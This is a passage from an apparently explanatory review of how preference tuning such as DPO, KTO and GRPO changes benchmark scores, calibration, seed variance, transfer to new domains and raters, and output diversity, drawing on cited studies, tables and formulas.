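| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.5 / 8.1 | 0.7 / 3.5 | 0.1 / 8.4 |

Training on selected pairs avoided 83% to 91% of the benchmark loss and gave at least as large a preference gain as training on the full data. With selected helpfulness pairs, Llama scored 85.6% on GSM8K, slightly above its score before tuning, compared with 76.3% after training on all the pairs. Its IFEval score was 78.5%, compared with 70.7% after training on all the pairs, and two points below its score before tuning. These models could therefore learn the preferences while avoiding most of the benchmark loss.

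Much of the recovery came from using less data, as the results for a random 5% show. It is less certain that selecting the pairs improved benchmark scores further. Nine HumanEval tasks account for most of the difference between the random and selected pairs in the Llama helpfulness test, and four do in the Qwen harmlessness test. Selection more clearly improved preference accuracy, especially on harmlessness. Kim and colleagues also used part of the benchmark data to choose their settings and calculate similarity, so the method might protect other abilities less well.

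Selective DPO, another selection method in the same tests, gives stronger evidence that the choice of pairs matters. It keeps the pairs on which models trained on other parts of the data have the lowest loss, which are roughly the easiest to learn. With 5% of the helpfulness pairs (about 2,200), it gave Llama a larger preference gain than BALIGN did (5.6 points), but the average benchmark score fell by 5.2 points, almost as much as with all 44,000 pairs. IFEval fell to 68.1%, compared with 80.2% for a random 5%.

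## How much of a benchmark change comes from scoring and chance?

A benchmark score can change when the model's ability has not. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used DPO to tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on its own answers to GSM8K's training problems. The test score rose from 10.7% to 16.5% under a rule that accepted the final number only in a set format, but fell from 62.9% to 42.9% under a more flexible rule for finding the number. Before explaining a gain or loss, we need to know whether the scoring produced it and whether it is larger than chance would produce.

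### Option probabilities and written answers

A tester can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, as in the original MMLU procedure, or by having the model write an answer and extracting its choice. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for comparing probabilities, which needs no program to interpret a written answer and gives the same result every time.

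First-token scoring can be wrong for a chat model, which may not begin its answer with a letter. If the model writes "The correct answer is C", its first word is "The", and the small probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D at that point may not match its final choice. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores badly misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma 7B's chat version scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8% by written answer. The 7B Llama 2 chat model scored 34.9% and 43.1%, while Mistral 7B's two scores were almost equal.

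Scoring a model by its written answers instead of by answer probabilities can raise or lower its result. On a set of cybersecurity questions in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. The scoring method changes which model ranks higher here, and no fixed correction can convert one score into the other. Preference tuning can change how a model opens its answers, so it can also change a probability-based score without changing what the model knows.

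### Chat templates and worked examples

Chat models are trained with a template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions. It scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers inside the chat template, and 75.8% when it was scored by the probabilities it gave each option after a plain prompt with five worked examples. When Verma used the chat template but scored the model by the probability of each answer letter coming first in its reply, it got 21.1%, worse than guessing. The same mismatch between template and scoring lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral 7B's by 1.6.

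The order of worked examples in a prompt can also change the score. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This is an extreme case from one model, but it shows why both checkpoints in a comparison need identical prompts.

It is hard to test a base model and a chatbot with identical prompts, because the base model has not learned the chat template. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested each model in its own format, so both the template and the weights changed between the base and SFT models, but only the weights changed between SFT and DPO. On 1,140 MMLU questions, DPO left Tülu 3 at 63% and moved OLMo 2 from 56% to 58%, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of that size.

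### When answers get longer

Testers usually cap the number of tokens in an answer. With a cap of 256, Verma's Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K, and 59% of its answers stopped at the cap. With a cap of 1,024, it scored 93.2%, and almost no answers stopped at the cap. Preference tuning often lengthens answers, so a cap that suited the starting model could cut off the tuned one in the middle of a correct solution.

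Finishing the answer isn't always enough, since a program still has to find the final number. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers with three rules:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the answer | 90.4% |
| Take the number after a set marker | 87.9% |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, otherwise take the last number | 54.6% |

The marker rule missed some correct answers that appeared elsewhere in the text, and the phrase rule often took a number from the middle of the working. Such rules are more likely to fail when a model adds a friendly closing remark or a check of its result. In RSI Arena, a missing final line accounted for much of the MiniMax-trained model's drop in benchmark score.

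Forcing models to keep to a format can itself lower their scores. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that GSM8K results fell by 30.5% when models were told to reply only with "Final answer:" and the answer, compared with a less rigid instruction, presumably because the models could no longer write out their working. A ten-point fall like the one Lan and colleagues measured in Qwen after DPO could come from worse arithmetic, a changed answer style or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

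### Calibration can change while accuracy stays the same

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability, so it doesn't measure calibration.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and its first choice is right in 40% of such cases. If tuning cubes the four probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, they become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The model still picks the same option and gets the same score, but it is now overconfident by 24 points.

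In 2023, OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on MMLU questions, and that post-training made this calibration much worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

Newer studies measure the effects of SFT and DPO on calibration separately. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B on question-answering tasks and found that the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. It attributes this to the imitation loss being lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs, whereas DPO's loss doesn't reward that match. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same difference in Qwen3-4B after training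 it with SFT and with DPO on the same data. But SFT can also damage calibration, as *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found for instruction tuning.

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a four-option test without guessing. It scores 70% on average if it guesses at random on the rest, and 60% if it answers "I don't know" to them. Tuning it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing would therefore lower its average score by ten points without reducing the number of questions it can answer.

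### Yuan's preregistered study

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) measured both a scoring error and a real loss in the same models. Yuan preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before running most of the experiment.

Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B eight times from the same SFT checkpoint, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. The loss combined a length-normalised form of DPO with a term that trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. Training updated 0.034% of the model's parameters. Of the 549 training pairs, 378 paired a long analytical answer about a company's financial filings with a shortened version that left out the figures and dates. The other 171 paired a correct request to a software tool with one that named the wrong tool.

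There were three tests, each with 160 questions about financial filings:

- Extraction: the model reads a passage and returns the company's stock symbol, the section of the filing and the date.
- Tool calls: the model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs.
- Routing: the model assigns a query to one of five categories by writing the category's label.

When the preference margin reached about 3, the models had mostly begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". With strict matching to the key, average extraction accuracy was 0.616, compared with 0.975 before tuning. After Yuan corrected the scoring to accept both forms, accuracy at the same checkpoint was 0.988. The models had largely dropped this habit by the end of training, so strict scoring would have made it look as if they had lost an ability and then regained it.

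The table shows the corrected results at the end of training. Yuan calculated one interval from the variation between the eight runs and another from the variation between questions.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Change in points | 90% interval (runs) | 90% interval (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% → 97.0% | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| Tool calls | 98.8% → 95.2% | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 |
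| Routing | 93.8% → 63.6% | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 |

Strict scoring can explain only part of the drop in routing accuracy. In 10.6% of their final answers, the models invented a label, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, and in another 25.8% they chose a valid label that was wrong. Even if every invented label counted as correct, accuracy would still have fallen by almost 20 points. Accuracy fell in all eight runs, by 17 to 45 points.

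Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its one-label answers are least like the long answers that the training favoured. But extraction held up, even though its answers are also short and the preference data didn't cover it directly either. Three tasks are too few to settle the cause. Yuan also didn't test a version without the imitation term, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from DPO.

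Yuan based the correction for "Item 1" on a pilot run but set the rule before running six of the eight seeds. Those six alone give the same verdicts, which eases the concern that Yuan chose the correction to improve the final result. The plan's dates come from Yuan's own records, which became public only in October 2026.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a change of zero. Results from a small benchmark often can't rule it out even when the loss is real, so a non-significant fall is not evidence that the model kept its ability. For example, if a coding score falls by 3 points with a 95% margin of error of 8, the fall isn't significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5.

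Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the largest change δ that would be small enough to ignore, then tests whether the data rule out both a loss of δ or more and a gain of δ or more. With each of the two tests at the 5% level, the model passes if

$$\text{90\% interval for the change}\subset(-\delta,\ \delta)$$

Yuan set δ at 5 points and required the intervals over questions and over runs, as well as at least seven of the eight runs, to fall within ±δ. Extraction passed. Tool calls failed narrowly because the interval over questions reached −5.3. The interval over runs stayed within the limits but excluded zero, so by that measure the loss was statistically significant but small enough to ignore. These results are compatible because one test checks whether the loss differs from zero and the other checks whether it is smaller than δ.

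The result depends on δ, and Yuan acknowledges that setting it at 5 points was a judgement. With a δ of 2 points, extraction would have failed too. Preference tuning often changes MMLU by less than 2 points, so supporting a claim that it preserved knowledge would require a smaller δ and a much larger test than Yuan's.

### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those that its designers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score, which measures how much it would typically vary with another such sample, is

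$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{1319}}\approx0.012$$

If a model scores 75% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 72.7% to 77.3%. If we treat the scores before and after tuning as independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, about 1.7 points, so a change needs to exceed 3.3 points to be significant at the 5% level.

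But the two scores aren't independent when both models answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because this removes much of the variation in difficulty. If the tuned model gains g questions and loses l, the standard error of the change is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

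Suppose that after tuning, a model correctly answers 20 GSM8K questions it used to get wrong, but misses 40 it used to get right. Its score falls by 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.6, which is statistically significant. If it instead gains 130 questions and loses 150, the score falls by the same amount, but the standard error is 1.3 and the fall could be due to chance. The average scores before and after tuning can be the same in both cases, so papers need to report the number of questions gained and lost.

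Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.2 points in the GSM8K example. Readers can use the single-score error as an estimate when a paper doesn't report the paired one. On HumanEval, this means a difference has to reach about 8 points to be distinguished from chance, more than any of the losses Kim and colleagues measured there.

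A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that this variation usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging several answers per question greatly reduces the noise. On HumanEval, averaging can lower the threshold from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

Some benchmarks contain fewer independent questions than they seem to. DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT scored worse, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 result that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

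### Differences between training runs

A paired comparison can show that one tuned model is worse than its starting model, but not that the same method would cause the same decline again, because another run with a different seed produces a different model.

In *CaveBench* (2026), two KTO runs on Qwen3.5-9B started from the same SFT model and used the same preference data. They scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one set of 200 reasoning questions, and both scored 14.5% on another set. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test.

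More questions don't reduce this variation, but more runs do. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the choice of questions contributes an error of SE_q, the average change over k runs has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\mathrm{SE}_q^2}$$

With a standard deviation between runs of σ = 2.3 points and a standard error from the sample of questions of SE_q = 1.2 points, the combined standard error of a score is 2.6 points for one run and 1.6 for the average of five. Many before-and-after results for DPO come from a single run per setting, so changes of two or three points are weak evidence about the method.

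### Twenty variants of DPO

Li's March 2026 study shows how much this matters for claims that one method beats another. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with plain DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds for each. Every run used preference pairs based on GSM8K's training problems, and Li tested the resulting models on GSM8K.

Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%. Its lead would be significant if it were the only comparison (p = 0.013), but Li made 19 comparisons with DPO. Even if no variant differed from DPO, 19 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 62% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0026. By that standard, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it scored lower,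 at 38.2%.

The variants may still differ in quality. From Li's figures, the uncorrected 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the lead could be a real and useful improvement. Li's claim that five seeds were enough to detect one-point differences is implausible given how much the DPO runs varied.

The training software also had a fault. It ignored the seed when ordering the data, so runs that were meant to be separate often came out identical. Li fixed this and retrained five methods three times each at this size, and the ranking stayed the same. But Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in scores the paper lists for every variant.

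*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the broad conclusion. Li used each variant's published settings, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method's settings on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse, mainly on preference-based tests.

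Li also found that the ranking of methods almost reversed between models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives GSM8K scores, under both scoring rules for the larger model.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

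Between the small model and the 7-billion-parameter one, SFT falls from first place to last under either scoring rule. SimPO rises from last to first under the strict rule but comes fourth under the flexible one. The flexible rule isn't necessarily fairer, because it found fewer correct answers from SimPO than the strict rule did and must therefore sometimes have picked the wrong number. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is uncertain because there were no genuine repeat runs. Results from a small model are a poor guide to which method will work best on a larger one, but part of this reversal comes from how the models formatted their answers.

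### What a before-and-after comparison must report

Miller's and Verma's recommendations, together with the problems in these studies, suggest a minimum:

- The exact checkpoints before and after preference tuning, the number of training runs and the score from each.
- The scoring method, chat template and worked examples, including their order, with any difference between the two checkpoints.
- The length cap, the rule for finding the answer, and the share of each model's answers that hit the cap or that the rule couldn't read.
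- The number of questions, how many the tuned model gained and lost, and a paired standard error that allows for related questions.
- The number of methods, settings and benchmarks that the researchers tried, including those that showed nothing.
- For any claim that tuning preserved an ability, the largest loss that the researchers decided in advance to ignore, and an interval that rules out a larger one.

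None of this would reveal test questions in the training data, which need a separate check.

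## Does preference tuning carry over to new domains and new raters?

We can test whether preference tuning carries over by changing the prompts or the raters and still asking which of two answers is better. This avoids the scoring problems of benchmarks, but judges' biases can still affect the results. Most of the evidence from these tests comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Researchers also use "generalise" in a weaker sense, to mean performing well on new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove limits on how often DPO and similar methods misrank such pairs when some of the training pairs are mislabelled. Generalising to a new domain or a new group of raters is harder.

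### Labellers who supplied no training data

Contractors who had supplied no training data for InstructGPT preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the 40 or so contractors who had. Ouyang and colleagues hired this second group in 2022 to check whether the model had learned only the first group's tastes.

The team also tested reward models with 6 billion parameters. They divided the original contractors into five groups and predicted each group's judgements with a model trained on the other four. The models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements were in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining contractors 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for contractors they hadn't trained on.

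The second group came from the same two hiring services as the first, although its members had not taken the screening test. The original contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The result shows that InstructGPT had not overfitted to particular individuals, but it gives little evidence of how well the model suits people with different backgrounds or needs. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) distinguishes changes in the mix of groups, the prompts each group writes, and what people within a group prefer. Ouyang and colleagues changed the individuals but kept all three of these fairly similar.

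### From Reddit posts to news articles in 2023

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained versions of LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on both kinds of text, but the two methods' win rates fell by about the same amount from Reddit posts to news articles.

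The reward model carried over well from Reddit summaries to news summaries, with its accuracy on comparisons falling from 75.8% to 71.6%. This drop may not mean the model became worse, because people agreed less about the news summaries, which lowers the highest accuracy any model could reach.

Kirk and colleagues also tested models that follow general instructions. On a moderately different set of prompts, RLHF and SFT again lost about the same amount. On prompts with several steps that build on one another, RLHF lost much less than SFT. The paper's summary concludes that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly when the change is large, but its discussion calls the results mixed once performance on familiar prompts is taken into account. The evidence for an advantage under large changes comes from the multi-step prompts, since the move from Reddit to news was also large and showed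 no such advantage.

### Two newer models, five methods and three changes of domain

In 2026, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the move from Reddit to news with base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, comparing SFT with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. They also moved from engineering to cooking questions, and from requests for help with cybercrime to requests involving violence and physical harm. They used GPT-5 nano to compare the models' summaries and advice with answers written by people.

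The study's main measure of transfer is the generalisation gap, the win rate in the training domain minus the win rate in the new one. The table gives Llama's results when all its training data came from Reddit.

| Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
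| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in the training domain and that GRPO prevents this. They attribute the difference to DPO's reliance on a fixed set of preference pairs, which can also lead to over-optimisation. They say DPO's gap is ten times GRPO's, but it is closer to eight.

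### Why the gap can't rank the methods

DPO and GRPO differ by only 0.7 points on news, so there is no reason on this evidence to choose GRPO for news summaries. DPO is the better choice for someone who needs summaries in both domains. A small gap between domains does not show that a model is good, because a model that won 20% of comparisons in both would have a gap of zero and be worse than either DPO or GRPO.

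The SFT model shows where the gaps come from. Write S for a win rate in the training domain, T for one in the new domain and G = S − T for the gap. For any method m applied after SFT,

$$G_m-G_{\text{SFT}}=(S_m-S_{\text{SFT}})-(T_m-T_{\text{SFT}})$$

A method widens the gap between the training domain and a new one whenever it helps more in the training domain, even if it helps a lot in both. DPO and GRPO gained about the same on news, the new domain (22.0 and 22.7 points). But DPO gained 30.3 points on Reddit, the training domain, which widened the gap by 8.3 points, while GRPO gained only 3.0 there, which narrowed it by 19.7.

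The base model had a gap of 29 points between domains before any tuning, so the gap partly reflects how hard the human summaries in each domain are to beat. These different starting points also make it hard to say what share of a gain carried over. When DPO moved to news, it kept 73% of its gain in percentage points but half on the Bradley–Terry scale, which accounts for the difficulty of raising an already high win rate.

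The ranking by gap gets worse when SFT uses both Reddit and news examples but the preference pairs still come only from Reddit:

| Model | Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap in points | News gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT, then DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT, then GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% | 7.2 | 3.4 |
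| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | 41.5% | 40.4% | 1.1 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | SFT, then DPO | 87.8% | 66.9% | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | SFT, then GRPO | 72.5% | 55.9% | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Here DPO has the larger gap in both models and the higher win rate in both domains. With only Reddit data, Olmo's gap was about −1 point after DPO and 8.3 after GRPO, the reverse of Llama's pattern. The claim that GRPO prevents specialisation thus depends on one model and one choice of SFT data.

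GRPO's result for Llama is also odd because training on Reddit preferences barely improved its Reddit summaries but greatly improved its news summaries. With PPO, the Reddit win rate fell by 15 points while the news win rate rose by 24. Karouzos and colleagues partly attribute this to PPO's instability, which they say made the model lose what it had learned about Reddit. Both methods may have changed something that matters more in news summaries, such as length, which the win rates don't control for. The team checked the judge against people only on the engineering and cooking questions, where its choices matched individual annotators' choices 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

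### Engineering answers to cooking questions

Karouzos and colleagues found gaps near zero when moving from engineering to cooking and conclude that the change of domain leaves helpfulness largely unaffected, but there was little improvement to carry over. The base Llama model won 61.4% of its comparisons on cooking questions, compared with 60.1% after SFT on engineering answers and 61.5% after DPO on engineering preferences.

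The researchers also suspected that the judge was failing to notice when an answer's manner didn't suit the question. One user asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The model trained on engineering preferences wrote about fat running off the pan, smoke and oven fires, while models that had seen cooking answers wrote about stock, gravy and French cooking. The standard judge tended to rate both kinds of answer as similarly helpful.

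Karouzos and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of instructions for the judge to reward a professional culinary manner and penalise engineering jargon. The table shows the effect on Llama's win rates on cooking questions.

| SFT data | Preference data | Standard judge | Judge told to consider manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | None | 60.1% | 57.1% |
| Engineering | Engineering | 61.5% | 57.6% |
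| Cooking | None | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| Cooking | Engineering | 64.7% | 61.9% |
| Larger model's cooking answers | Larger model's cooking answers | 75.5% | 79.0% |

The models trained on engineering answers lost three to four points, which the researchers take as evidence that they had learned the wrong manner of writing. But models whose SFT used real cooking answers lost about as much. The new instructions seem to have favoured the larger model's polished prose over the way people write on a cooking forum, regardless of which forum the smaller model had learned from.

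The turkey example is also not clear-cut. The user had asked whether the vegetables stop dripping fat from smoking or burning, so an answer about fat and smoke was relevant. A judge that scores it lower for sounding like an engineer may be applying a convention the user didn't care about.

### From cybercrime to violence

The safety score was the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag as unsafe. It doesn't measure helpfulness, since an irrelevant answer would also pass.

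Some of this training carried over well. Applying KTO directly to the base Olmo model, using preferences about cybercrime, raised its safety score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence and physical harm. DPO used the same way reached 55.2% on cybercrime and 58.1% on violence and physical harm.

Llama's results after SFT and GRPO were much weaker, rising from the base model's 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence. The model had learned little about refusing cybercrime requests, so poor transfer isn't the main reason for its low score on violence.

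### Synthetic examples from the new domain

The largest gains came from training on the new domain. Nobody had compared answers in that domain, so Karouzos and colleagues used pseudo-labelling. They had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write new answers and automatically marked each as better than the human-written original. With these data, Llama's news win rate reached 83.4% after SFT alone and 78.5% after SFT and DPO. A tenth of the data gave similar rates of 83.7% and 77.1%.

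The improvement could have come from the larger model's better writing or from the match between the training and test domains. To separate these two effects, the team also had the larger model summarise Reddit posts.

| The larger model's summaries of | Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | SFT | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Reddit posts | SFT, then DPO | 90.5% | 62.9% |
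| News articles | SFT | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| News articles | SFT, then DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the matching domain, since the same model wrote both sets of summaries and the news summaries helped far more with news. But a matching domain can't explain why the news summaries also helped more with Reddit posts. After SFT, the model that had learned from news summaries won 95.7% of comparisons on those posts, compared with 72.4% for the one that had learned from Reddit summaries. The larger model may have written fuller summaries of the news articles, which were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts.

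The test also favours this kind of training. GPT-5 nano chose the larger model's answer over the human one in 96.5% of 200 comparisons, and it then judged whether the tuned model's answers beat human ones. A high win rate shows that the tuned model learned to write like the larger one. Without human ratings of the summaries, we don't know how much readers would value the change.

Synthetic data also brought safety scores above 95% for most methods, but not for DPO on Olmo. After SFT on the larger model's safe answers, Olmo scored 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, but adding DPO lowered these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop with the same data. Razin and colleagues had also seen DPO weaken refusals it was meant to strengthen.

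### Loss of diversity

A model can win more comparisons by giving almost the same answer every time. To measure this, Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. One of their measures converts each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtracts the average similarity between the vectors from 1:

$$D(x)=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

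Here K is 16, eᵢ is the vector for summary i, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A score of zero means all the summaries are alike in meaning by this measure.

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that repeated summaries of the same text were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT, in both wording and meaning. Summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike. Increasing the KL penalty reduced diversity further and lowered win rates. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

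Karouzos and colleagues' results for Llama on news articles show how much diversity also depends on the data:

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on both, preferences from Reddit | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
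| Larger model's news summaries | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every preference method reduced diversity when the data came only from Reddit. With the larger model's summaries, diversity collapsed after SFT and before preference tuning, and PPO and GRPO then restored some of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training on fresh samples preserves diversity, but PPO, which trains this way, had the lowest diversity score with Reddit data alone.

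The model tuned with DPO on the larger model's summaries also reused a template. About 10% of its summaries opened with "The article discusses", went on to what the author argues or describes, and finished with what the article recommends, whether the subject was food, a Greek island or football. The same pattern appeared in 10.5% of the larger model's summaries and 0.2% of those written by people. The judge saw one summary at a time, so it could not notice the repetition. Consistency may be welcome in news summaries, since an article has only so many main points, but a model that produces sixteen versions of one idea is much less useful for stories or brainstorming.

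### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama and Qwen models of 8 billion parameters to test how well reward models judge answers from unfamiliar data sets. The paper studies weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

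For each data set, the researchers trained a small model, with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, on half of the original preference labels. The small model then labelled the other half, and the large Llama model learned only from those labels. The table shows how often the large model picked the preferred answer.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
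|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3% | 62.7% | 76.7% |

Each of the three models did best on data like its training data. The model trained on HelpSteer3 was barely better than guessing on Anthropic's data, while the one trained on Anthropic's data did fairly well on HelpSteer3. A score of 72.6% on Anthropic's comparisons may be close to the limit, since Im and Li cite concerns that more than a quarter of the labels in data sets such as HH-RLHF are noise.

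Le and colleagues describe their large models as failing to transfer, which is too strong if the comparison is with the small models that taught them. With the plain training method, the large model was more accurate than its teacher in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar data sets. The failure is clearer in comparison with a large model trained on the new data set's own labels. For the move from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's data, this shortfall has two parts:

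$$\underbrace{72.64-54.42}_{\text{shortfall}\,=\,18.22}=\underbrace{(72.64-60.98)}_{\text{different data set}\,=\,11.66}+\underbrace{(60.98-54.42)}_{\text{weaker labels}\,=\,6.56}$$

The middle figure, 60.98%, is the accuracy of a large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels and tested on Anthropic's data. Across all the tests, the average shortfall was 6.4 points, and 5.2 of those points remained with the original labels. Most of the shortfall therefore came from changing data sets, and better labels from the old domain would not have removed that part.

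We can't tell which difference between the data sets mattered most. People labeled Anthropic's data and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. The preferred answers average 56 tokens in Anthropic's data and 389 in HelpSteer3, and the prompts differ too. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers would need different groups to judge the same answers to the same prompts.

Le and colleagues improved transfer by penalising the large model when its internal representations of an answer moved too far from those of the pretrained model. The average shortfall on unfamiliar data fell from 6.4 to 5.4 points. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on Anthropic's data rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, but for the Qwen model it fell from 59.4% to 56.8%. The Llama reward models also got better at choosing the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, gaining an average of 2.2 points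 over plain training. Le and colleagues did not tune a language model with these reward models.

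## When does a benchmark gain show that a model has generalised?

A preference-tuned model can improve on tasks outside its preference data, or get no worse at them, without having generalised, though researchers often conclude from either result that it has. If a model scores higher on algebra after training on chat comparisons, it may already have been able to do the algebra and become better at writing it out. The preference pairs may also have contained algebra problems, or even the test questions themselves.

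| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
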